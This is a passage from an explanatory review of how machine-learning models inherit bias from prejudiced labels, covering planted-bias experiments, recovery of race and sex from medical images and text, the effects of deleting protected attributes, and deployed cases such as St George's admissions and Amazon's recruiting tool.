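A network trained on biased labels can also predict them better by learning who belongs to which group. Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease models and retrained only the final layer to predict the protected attribute. Models trained on the altered labels stored more information about the attribute when it was easier to identify from the images. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind.

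The harm also depends on how developers choose the cut-off. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They divided the dataset either by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly, or into random thirds, which it could not identify at all. They mislabelled images from 30% of the patients in the milder of the two "dense" categories, but only within one group. For each model, they chose a cut-off that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would exceed. The table shows the mislabelled group's true positive rate.

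| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No planted bias | Cut-off from correct labels | Cut-off from biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

Nearly all of the drop in performance on the Hologic images came from the choice of cut-off. Mislabelled images of dense tissue count as "not dense" but still get fairly high scores, so the cut-off has to rise to keep the apparent error rate at 10%. When the validation set had correct labels, the cut-off fell along with the scores and the model worked almost as well as before. Correcting the validation labels did not restore performance for the smaller groups, because Hologic images largely determined the cut-off for everyone. When the mislabelled group was a random third, the biased cut-off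 reduced the true positive rate of all three thirds to about 0.83.

### A planted advantage for men in university admissions

Isley and colleagues planted bias in admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The scores ranged from 4 to 20, and most were between 10 and 17. The researchers treated the original scores as the true outcome and created biased labels by adding an average of b points to the men's scores and subtracting the same average from the women's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest average gap they planted between the sexes was 5 points.

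The researchers converted each applicant's CV, essays, references and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. These embeddings and some structured data made up about 1,000 inputs per applicant. Gender was left out of the inputs, but a model could still predict it almost perfectly from the embeddings, with an AUC of 0.996.

Isley and colleagues then trained a linear model on the biased labels and imagined a university that admits the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As the planted advantage grew, the share of women admitted fell steeply, to almost zero when b was 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because the model ranked weaker men above stronger women.

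To measure the model's bias directly, the researchers had a language model write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles, family words such as "daughter" and memberships such as sororities. Switching from female to male raised an applicant's apparent probability of being male by 0.91 on average. By the researchers' formula for inherited bias, the model should therefore have passed on 91% of the planted gap, and the measured differences closely matched this prediction.

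With no planted advantage, the model scored the female versions 0.64 points higher (standard error 0.56). The officers' own scores showed no significant gender difference among applicants with similar qualifications. Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted-variable bias caused this difference, because the embeddings may have missed some qualifications associated with gender.

The main results did not depend on the type of model or on who made the embeddings. The researchers also planted a bias in favor of white applicants among those from the United States. These applicants' race could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.92, and models trained on the embeddings again reproduced the bias.

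### Redaction, other corrections and rubrics

One possible remedy is redaction, in which a language model replaces names with a placeholder and words such as "she" with "they" before computing the embeddings. Models could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 0.81, using subtle patterns in the remaining text. Redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so an audit that compares them will always find no bias, even though a model trained on the redacted applications can still learn to mark down real women.

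Orthogonalisation changes the embeddings so that no input is correlated with gender. It pushes the admission rates of men and women towards equality, which penalises whichever group has the better applicants. In this experiment, it left a moderate audit gap and produced a weaker admitted class than the rubric method described below.

Marginalisation scores the male and female versions of each application and takes a weighted average. This also guarantees an audit gap of zero, and generally worked better than the other two corrections. But it removed the slight preference for women that the model had shown before any bias was planted. That preference had been making up for qualifications missing from the embeddings, so removing it put women at an unfair disadvantage.

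Isley and colleagues propose starting instead with the qualifications that matter. They wrote a rubric with the admissions staff of 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects, seniority at work and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model extracted these measures from each application. The measures predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.62. Models trained on them had almost no audit gap at any level of planted bias. They also admitted more women than any alternative, and a class with higher original scores.

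Giving a model both the rubric and the embeddings moved its predictions closer to the biased labels but further from the original scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that dropping inputs helps in this situation.

The test favours the rubric in one respect, because the officers' scores served as the true outcome and the researchers had based the rubric on the officers' own scoring guide, revising it when early models disagreed strongly with the officers. The classes chosen with the rubric were competitive but not always the best when measured by earlier grades and standard test results. The researchers repeated the experiment with students who had enrolled in 2024, using their first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome. The students chosen with the rubric were again better than those chosen with the embeddings, and the choices depended less on the planted advantage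 for men.

A rubric offers less protection if the prejudice concerns one of its criteria. Isley and colleagues tested this by planting an advantage for graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still had almost no audit gap and admitted more women than the embedding models. But they learned to overvalue those degrees, and when the planted advantage was large enough, they admitted a weaker class than the embedding models did.

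### Measuring progress with biased labels

In these experiments, the researchers could detect the harm because they had kept the original labels. Developers usually have only the biased labels, and a model that is getting worse can appear to improve when measured against them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with active learning, which saves money on annotation by letting a partly trained model select the examples to label next.

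They used the Adult data and treated its recorded incomes as an already biased measure of the income people deserve, whereas Ceccon and colleagues corrupted the recorded incomes. To simulate the true outcome, they gave positive labels to randomly chosen low-earning women until the same proportion of women and men had one. They then trained a model on recorded income, starting with 10 labelled people and adding as many as 200 more, chosen by a method meant to improve both accuracy and fairness.

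The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by recorded income, and the difference shrank as the data grew. When judged by the simulated true outcome, however, it was less accurate for women, and the difference widened with more data. The true positive rate gap showed the same pattern. Some methods buy more labels for whichever group has the lower measured accuracy, so here they would have bought more for men. Li and colleagues add that comparing several models on such measurements can lead a developer to choose the wrong one.

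The size of the effect depends partly on the simulation. The inputs do not show which low-earning women received a positive label, so even a model trained on the simulated true outcome would miss many of them.

Bias can also affect how annotators draw. In image segmentation, a model learns from human outlines to mark the pixels that belong to an object. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, planted bias in 30,000 pictures of faces by shrinking the outlines for a share of the women. They then measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the reference outlines. When the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points when measured against the unaltered outlines, but fell from 11.4 to 10.0 when measured against the altered ones.

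Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". It can also exaggerate a gap. When they enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points, but the true gap was only 1.7. A developer who doesn't know which kind of mistake the annotators made therefore can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

The researchers also tried to detect the bias without the correct outlines, by looking for pixels where a model's high-confidence prediction differed from the annotation. The estimated error rate for women was 3.1% with none of the women's outlines altered. It rose to 9.3% when the researchers altered a quarter of them and 15.0% when they altered half, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when they altered all of them, because the model had learned the altered style and its predictions no longer differed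 from the annotations. The method therefore needs enough correct labels for the errors to stand out.

Constraints that push a model towards equal treatment did not reduce the true gap on the faces, nor did standard methods for handling random labelling errors. Parikh and colleagues did better by teaching the model each group's annotation style and then having it draw every outline in the men's style. This reduced the gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points when half of the women's outlines were wrong, and from 21.0 to 8.9 points when all of them were. The method requires someone to decide which group has the better labels, and it uses the protected attribute during training.

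Biased test labels can make a fairness correction appear to lower accuracy when it actually raises it. *ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on a school dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training every model on the biased ones. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when the models were tested on the biased labels, but with higher accuracy when they were tested on the unbiased ones.

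### A network that exaggerates its annotators' bias

A model can end up more biased than the people who labelled its data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at 12 faces for half a second and judge whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions, so the researchers knew the right answers, half of which were "more sad". Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

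A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets of faces as "more sad". To find out why, the researchers retrained it on labels with the same small bias but different amounts of random error. Bias here means the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
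| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row is an extreme case of a cut-off widening a gap. If 53% of the labels are "sad" whatever the faces look like, the best score for every set of faces is 0.53, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the network always answers "sad". The participants' answers were only 63% accurate, which left the scores for many sets of faces close enough to the cut-off for a small bias to decide the result. People who studied other participants' answers and then judged new faces did not exaggerate the bias in this way.

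The network also influenced other people. A new group of 50 participants judged each set of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at the start of the study to 61% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. If people who work with a biased model also label the data for its successor, the successor may start with a larger bias.

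The bias in this experiment concerned emotion rather than a social group. The calculation would be similar for a slight prejudice in hiring, as long as the model could identify the group.

### How closely planted bias resembles prejudice

Planted bias is usually much simpler than real bias. Ceccon and colleagues flipped positive labels at random within a group, so an outstanding candidate was as likely to lose a positive label as a borderline one. Real labellers may react to a particular college, accent or swear word, or discriminate only in borderline cases. Stanley and colleagues tried to be more realistic by mislabelling only the less extreme of the dense images, and the experiment with favoured degrees examined a prejudice against something other than gender itself. Few of these experiments tested errors in both directions. The flip rate is also arbitrary, since nobody knows whether 2%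 or 20% better matches a given set of hiring records.

The labels researchers treat as true may already be biased. COMPAS records whether people were caught reoffending, which depends on policing. Jones and colleagues accept that some of their medical datasets probably contained missed diagnoses before they added any. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", meaning only that they did not alter it. Such flaws make the size of any one gap unreliable. The increase in a gap after researchers plant bias is more trustworthy, because they test the models with and without planted bias against the same labels.

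The flaw matters more when the conclusion depends on which labels are correct. Li and colleagues treated the labels in the Davidson dataset as correct in their experiment on offensive tweets, although Sap and colleagues suspect those labels are biased against African American English. If that suspicion is right, the experiment compared a very biased set of labels with a less biased one, and its measurements of the true gap are distorted.

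## Tests of models with and without the protected attribute

A developer with real records usually doesn't know which labels are wrong, but can still run two tests. The first is to delete the protected attribute and try to predict it from the remaining inputs, which usually works at least partly. The second is to train the same model with and without the attribute and compare the decisions. The results of this second test seem contradictory, because deleting sex or race has helped the protected group in some studies and hurt it in others.

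### Recovering race from medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists have generally assumed that such images do not reveal race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

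The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation, such as differences in body build or illness. They found none that came close to matching the images:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.95–0.96 |
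| Chest X-rays | Above 0.95 |

The signal was also spread across the image. One ninth of a chest X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole, and networks still succeeded on images filtered until no anatomy was visible. A developer therefore can't remove race by cropping out one region. Radiologists can't see the signal, so they would not notice from the images if a diagnostic model misused it.

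Other kinds of scan may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that neural networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race much less well. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Newer evidence supports the original finding for chest X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images, and found that the model's internal features revealed more about patients' demographics than the radiologists could see.

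### Recovering race and sex from text

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and White patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. They deleted words that name a race, such as "Caucasian", and from the New York notes they also deleted neighbourhoods and other revealing place names. Models could still predict race from the redacted notes, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 physicians each read ten of the redacted Boston notes, they correctly identified the patient's race only 54% of the time, and they described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

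Some clues were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients, so a mention of either suggested that the patient was Black. Other clues may reflect how staff observe and describe people. "Bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, although Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients. They suggest that staff may miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race reduced the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

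De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, ran a similar test for sex on online biographies of people in 21 occupations. They removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained models on 42,000 of the biographies to predict sex from the remaining text. The sample had equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so a model could not do well just by guessing that nurses are women and surgeons are men. The best model was right 68.2% of the time. This figure is an accuracy, not an AUC, so it isn't directly comparable with the results for race.

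### What a model stores and what it uses

These results show that the information is available, but a model trained for another purpose may ignore it. To test for this, researchers often retrain only the final layer of a disease-detection network to predict the protected attribute, as Jones and colleagues did. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the medical imaging study, did this for race with a chest X-ray network and got an AUC of 0.86. The network had learned features that reveal race, although nobody had trained it to predict race. Researchers say such a network encodes race.

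*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why recovering race from a network's features does not prove that the network uses race to predict disease. The final layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features it receives. Suppose it receives two features, and disease depends on their sum while race depends on their difference. A new final layer can recover race by subtracting one feature from the other, but the original layer only adds them. If the sum and the difference are unrelated, the disease prediction contains no information about race.

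A network can encode race without having seen an X-ray in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six networks in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Other developers had trained four of them on everyday images. When given chest X-rays, all six produced features that distinguished Black from White patients, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.90.

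To measure whether a network uses a protected attribute, researchers have to change what the network encodes and see whether its predictions change. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave a network that detects fluid around the lungs a second task, predicting the patient's age. By adjusting how training responded to this task, they made the network store more or less information about age. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that stored more about age also had larger differences in error rates between age groups.

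In the original data, the rank correlation between how much information about age a network stored and how much its performance varied with age was only 0.22. Brown and colleagues then removed some older patients without the condition and some younger ones with it, so that the average age of ill and healthy patients differed by 11 years instead of 3. The correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation. Among networks that stored a similar amount of information about age, the average performance difference per decade of life was 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

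The same method gave different results for other tasks. In a model that detects enlarged hearts, versions that encoded race more strongly were less fair to Black or White patients, and some versions that encoded it less strongly were fairer without being less accurate. In a model that recognises skin conditions, the error rates for acne differed greatly by age, but changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly affect these differences. Something else was causing them, so removing age information would not have solved the problem.

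Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a stronger link between encoding and unfair errors. They compared many chest X-ray models on five combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 between how well a model's features predicted the attribute and how much its error rates differed between groups. The models were trained with different settings, which could have affected both measures. But methods that discourage a network from encoding or using group information also reduced the gaps in error rates, often with little loss of accuracy.

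Those improvements did not always carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the models that were fairer on the original hospital's images tended to be less fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, possibly because the relationship between a patient's group and a disease varies from place to place, so a model that relies on it makes different mistakes in each.

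Kim and colleagues were more sceptical. They removed the part of each network's features that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained the disease classifier, and measured how far its AUC fell. Sex could be predicted from the features with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001, and removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which the networks encoded less strongly than sex or race, lowered it most, by 0.018. The models' AUC differed between racial groups by about 0.07, and removing race hardly changed this gap.

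This test has two weaknesses. A more flexible model could still recover race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, so an equally flexible disease classifier could still use race. AUC within a group is also poor at detecting label bias. If a model lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, their ranking and AUC would stay the same, but more of the ill patients would fall below a fixed cut-off. Kim and colleagues found much larger racial gaps in error rates at a cut-off than in AUC, but they used the gaps in AUC to test the effect of removing race.

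If a model can infer a person's group from its inputs, that information can help it predict biased labels. Adam and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an invented treatment decision to the records of 4,028 adults, half of them Black and half White. They randomly chose half of the patients to have a condition that needed treatment, then assigned the treatment more often to the White patients who needed it. They trained a model on these decisions, using only the condition and the redacted notes as inputs. When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points, and when the rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by almost 10. The model therefore reproduced about a third of the difference in treatment, although the physicians could hardly detect race in such notes.

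### Where removal narrows the gap

Deleting the attribute can still help. De-Arteaga and colleagues also built models to predict occupation from their full set of 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, with and without names and pronouns. When these were included, one model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but would have been 11.6% of the surgeons a recruiter found with the model. Across occupations, the models tended to miss members of whichever sex was rarer in the occupation.

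Removing the names and pronouns reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The models still did worse on whichever sex was rarer in an occupation. One network's attention to the word "women" also increased, which suggests that it was using the word as a proxy for sex. The labels in this study were people's stated occupations, so prejudiced labelling did not cause the gaps. The models had learned that most surgeons are men and used sex as evidence of occupation, even when a biography described a surgeon.

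Höltgen and Oliver make the strongest case for removal. They tested logistic regression and boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, with and without the protected attribute. They deleted sex or race from two US census datasets, each with more than a million people, and gender or citizenship from records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland. The models predicted whether someone had a high income, had a job, or would find one. Accuracy never fell by more than 1% and sometimes rose, while the selection gap shrank by 15% to 80%. Deleting sex produced the largest reductions, and deleting race reduced the gap by about 20%.

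A simple example from New York shows how this happens. Höltgen and Oliver trained a logistic model to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, using only education and sex. It selected men with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, but selected women only if they had a master's. When the researchers deleted sex, men and women needed the same education:

| Model's inputs | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
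|---|---|---|---|
| Education and sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Education only | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Deleting the protected attribute barely changes accuracy because it mostly affects decisions about people near the cut-off. Suppose a group of women with identical files makes up 5% of a population that is half female, and 48% of the group have a positive label. Rejecting them all is correct for 52% of them, and selecting them all is correct for 48%. Selecting them instead of rejecting them therefore reduces overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but raises the share of women selected by 10 points.

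Höltgen and Oliver apply this to an Austrian system for deciding which unemployed people to offer expensive job training. The system divides people by their predicted chances of finding work and offers the training only to the middle group. A published version of the model gives women a lower score than otherwise identical men, and lowers it further for women, but not men, who care for relatives or children. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst chances, which would not get the training. Defenders said the model reflected people's real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, Austria had still not put the system into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote in 2025.

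They did not have the Austrian data, so they built similar models from the Swiss records. This table shows the share of people the models placed in the group without training:

| Model | Gender among the inputs | Men | Women | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression | No | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees | Yes | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
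| Boosted trees | No | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Deleting gender from the boosted trees reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 1.6 and had almost no effect on the AUC. When a model predicts this well without gender, it is hard to argue that gender is needed to reflect people's real chances. The comparison doesn't show that either model sends the right people to training, because training may not help people with middling chances the most. Höltgen and Oliver also warn against concluding that deletion is enough to make a model fair, or that it is always the better choice. They recommend testing both versions.

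### Where removal hurts the protected group

Diabetes screening is the clearest example of harm. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 US adults to estimate who has diabetes with two models. One model used age and body mass index, and the other also used race and ethnicity. The researchers assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk of having diabetes is above 1.5%, because below that the cost and inconvenience outweigh the benefit.

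At the same age and body mass index, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to have diabetes than White patients. The model without race averaged over these differences, so it underestimated the risk for the first three groups and overestimated it for White patients. For example, it estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, which was too low to recommend screening, but about 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. Overall, leaving out race meant almost 14% of Asian patients missed a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients got one they did not need.

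Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A risk score for criminal defendants that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and a judge who relies on it may detain women who are less dangerous than men with the same score. However, if police are less likely to arrest women than men for the same offence, some of the recorded difference in reoffending is label bias.

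*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated different anti-discrimination laws using data from an online non-mortgage lender. In the simulations, banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. The harm came from omitted-variable bias in traditional statistical models, and from changes in which other inputs the developers' procedures created and selected in machine learning models.

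Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, use invented hiring data to show how deleting gender can hurt women. In their data, women tend to have less experience than equally suitable men. A model with gender as an input learned to allow for this by giving men a slightly lower score than women with the same experience. Women were about a third of the applicants and 27% of those the model selected. When Reid and O'Callaghan deleted gender, the model had to apply the same standard of experience to everyone. Women fell to 17% of those selected, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. Because they designed the data to have this pattern, the example shows that such harm is possible but not how often it happens.

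### Why the comparisons disagree

Deleting the protected attribute tends to help a group if the model had scored its members worse than people whose other inputs were the same, and to hurt a group if it had scored them better. In the New York example, the model gave women lower scores than equally educated men, so deleting sex helped them. In the hiring simulation, the model gave women higher scores than equally experienced men, so deleting sex hurt them. Deleting race from the diabetes model lowered Asian patients' scores, which put them at a disadvantage because a higher score leads to a useful test.

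The difference in scores lost by removing gender may have been a prejudice or a useful correction, depending on the labels. Suppose 1,000 applicants, 700 men and 300 women, all have six years of experience. If 40% of the men and 60% of the women are suitable and the labels are correct, a model with gender as an input scores the men 0.40 and the women 0.60. Without gender, it scores everyone 0.46. If applicants need a score of 0.5 to get an interview, removing gender means that none of the 300 women get one, although most of them are suitable.

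Now suppose that recruiters wrongly rejected a third of the suitable women. Only 40% of the women then have a positive label, the same share as the men, so the model scores everyone 0.40 whether or not it uses gender. Both versions reproduce the recruiters' prejudice, which has exactly cancelled out the women's higher rate of suitability. A developer who compared them would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that gender was irrelevant. Comparing models with and without the protected attribute can therefore miss label bias altogether.

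The choice of label also explains why adding race improved the diabetes model but made a health-spending model less fair in the work of Mhasawade and colleagues. The diabetes survey included laboratory data, so its labels depended less on access to care than medical spending does. If the labels were instead diagnoses from doctors who tested Asian patients too rarely, adding race might lower those patients' scores rather than raise them.

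Höltgen and Oliver leave this question open because they measured accuracy against the recorded outcomes. The models with and without sex as an input were nearly equally accurate, but that does not show which is right. In New York, the model without sex selected more women than men because the women had more education, although fewer women than men earned over $50,000. This is a mistake if the purpose is to predict income, but it may be an improvement if an employer uses income as a stand-in for skill and women are underpaid.

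Deleting a protected attribute changes a model's predictions more when the remaining inputs are weak proxies for it. Age and body mass index reveal little about race, so deleting race changed the diabetes scores substantially. The original admissions files identified gender almost perfectly, so leaving gender out did little to stop the model from favouring men. Weak proxies make deletion more effective against prejudiced labels, but also more harmful when the attribute contains useful information that the other inputs lack.

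Studies can disagree because they use different measures of fairness. With race as an input, the diabetes model recommended screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients, a selection gap of 17 percentage points. Without race, the figures would be roughly 79% and 85%, a gap of about 6 points. Removing race therefore made the model fairer by the selection gap, the measure that Höltgen and Oliver use, but less fair by calibration, because the same score no longer meant the same risk for both groups. A smaller selection gap is a good sign if the original gap came from prejudice, but here most of it came from a difference in risk.

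The benefit of including race in the diabetes model was also smaller than these percentages suggest. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that most patients get the same recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changes are mostly close to the threshold, where the benefit of a test barely exceeds its cost. Coots and colleagues suggest that the same is true of many other medical decisions. This is also why Höltgen and Oliver could delete an attribute with so little loss of accuracy.

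But a borderline decision can matter much more to the person it affects than to the organisation making it. A patient just above the screening threshold loses little by missing the test, because its expected benefits only slightly outweigh its drawbacks. An employer may also lose little by rejecting a borderline applicant, but the applicant misses out on the job.

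## Deployed systems trained on past human decisions

Researchers built most of the models described so far to study them. Organisations have also applied models trained on past decisions to real applicants, patients and benefit claimants. The evidence from these cases is patchier, because outsiders can rarely examine a system's labels, inputs and decisions together.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

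In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wanted to automate this work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to imitate them, which he hoped would also make selection more consistent. By 1979 the program's results closely matched the assessors' grades, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

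The selectors' gradings therefore served as the labels. The application form did not ask about race, but the program used surnames and places of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". In December 1986, two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The commission found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average.

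Those penalties are hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the government said that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures.

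The program's prejudice probably came from data on earlier admissions, since Franglen told colleagues that its rules did, but the program could have been more or less biased than the selectors. The editorial concludes that it added no bias of its own and only reproduced theirs, citing a correlation of 90–95% between the program's gradings and the selectors'. IEEE Spectrum describes that figure instead as the share of gradings on which they agreed. Neither version of the figure rules out added bias. Even if the gradings matched for 95% of 2,000 applicants, they would have differed for 100, which is more than the 60 who may have lost an interview.

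Franglen fitted his rules by hand, and a modern training procedure would adjust them automatically, but developers still check models in much the same way. He compared his program's results with the selectors', so reproducing their prejudice counted as success. The case also shows that leaving race off a form does not keep it out of decisions. The main difference is that Franglen's program inferred race in an explicit step, which anyone with access could read. A modern model can pick up the same information from many inputs without anyone writing such a step.

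The missing question about race also made the discrimination harder to notice. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so St George's seemed to be doing relatively well. Nobody could compare these figures with the share of applicants from ethnic minorities, because no one had collected that data. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the form.

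### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known hiring case comes from a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs.

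By 2015, Amazon had realised that its recruiting system was not gender-neutral when it rated candidates for software developer and other technical posts. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but that left thousands of others that might act as proxies for gender.

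Dastin does not say what label the models predicted or whether sex was an input. Dastin attributes the bias to training on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men, but an excess of men is not enough to explain it. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and recruiters hire 10% of each. Nine tenths of the people hired are men, but "women's" is just as common on the CVs of people hired as on those of people rejected. Nothing in this data would lead a model trained to tell the two groups apart to penalise the word.

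If the label was a past hiring decision, prejudiced recruiters could have caused the penalty for the word "women's" by rejecting suitable women. If the models instead learned to favour CVs like those of past candidates, they could have penalised any word that was rare among them. Isley and colleagues offer a third explanation, omitted-variable bias. For instance, if hiring depended on a fair coding test that women passed less often than men, and the CVs did not include the results, a model would learn that "women's" predicts rejection even though every hiring decision was fair.

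Dastin gives no evidence of how well applicants could do the job, which might help to distinguish between these explanations. He also doesn't report how large the penalties were or whether any woman lost a job because of them. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

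### Hiring software in court

Rejected applicants have since sued over hiring software that many employers use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in northern California, Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. In July 2024, the court let him pursue a claim that the tools had a disparate impact, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary permission for a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over.

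These rulings affect who can be sued and how, but neither established whether the software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. In granting preliminary certification, the court decided whether applicants could proceed together.

In another case, which began in August 2025, Arshon Harper alleges that Sirius XM's hiring software disadvantaged Black applicants by relying on proxies for race such as education, employment history and zip code. The complaint is only one side's account. To show that the software inherited prejudice from labels, Harper would need evidence of what it was trained to predict and how those labels were produced.

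### A health-care algorithm that predicted spending

A model can learn unfair labels even if nobody judged the people in the data. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Many of these systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, and industry estimates suggest that such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

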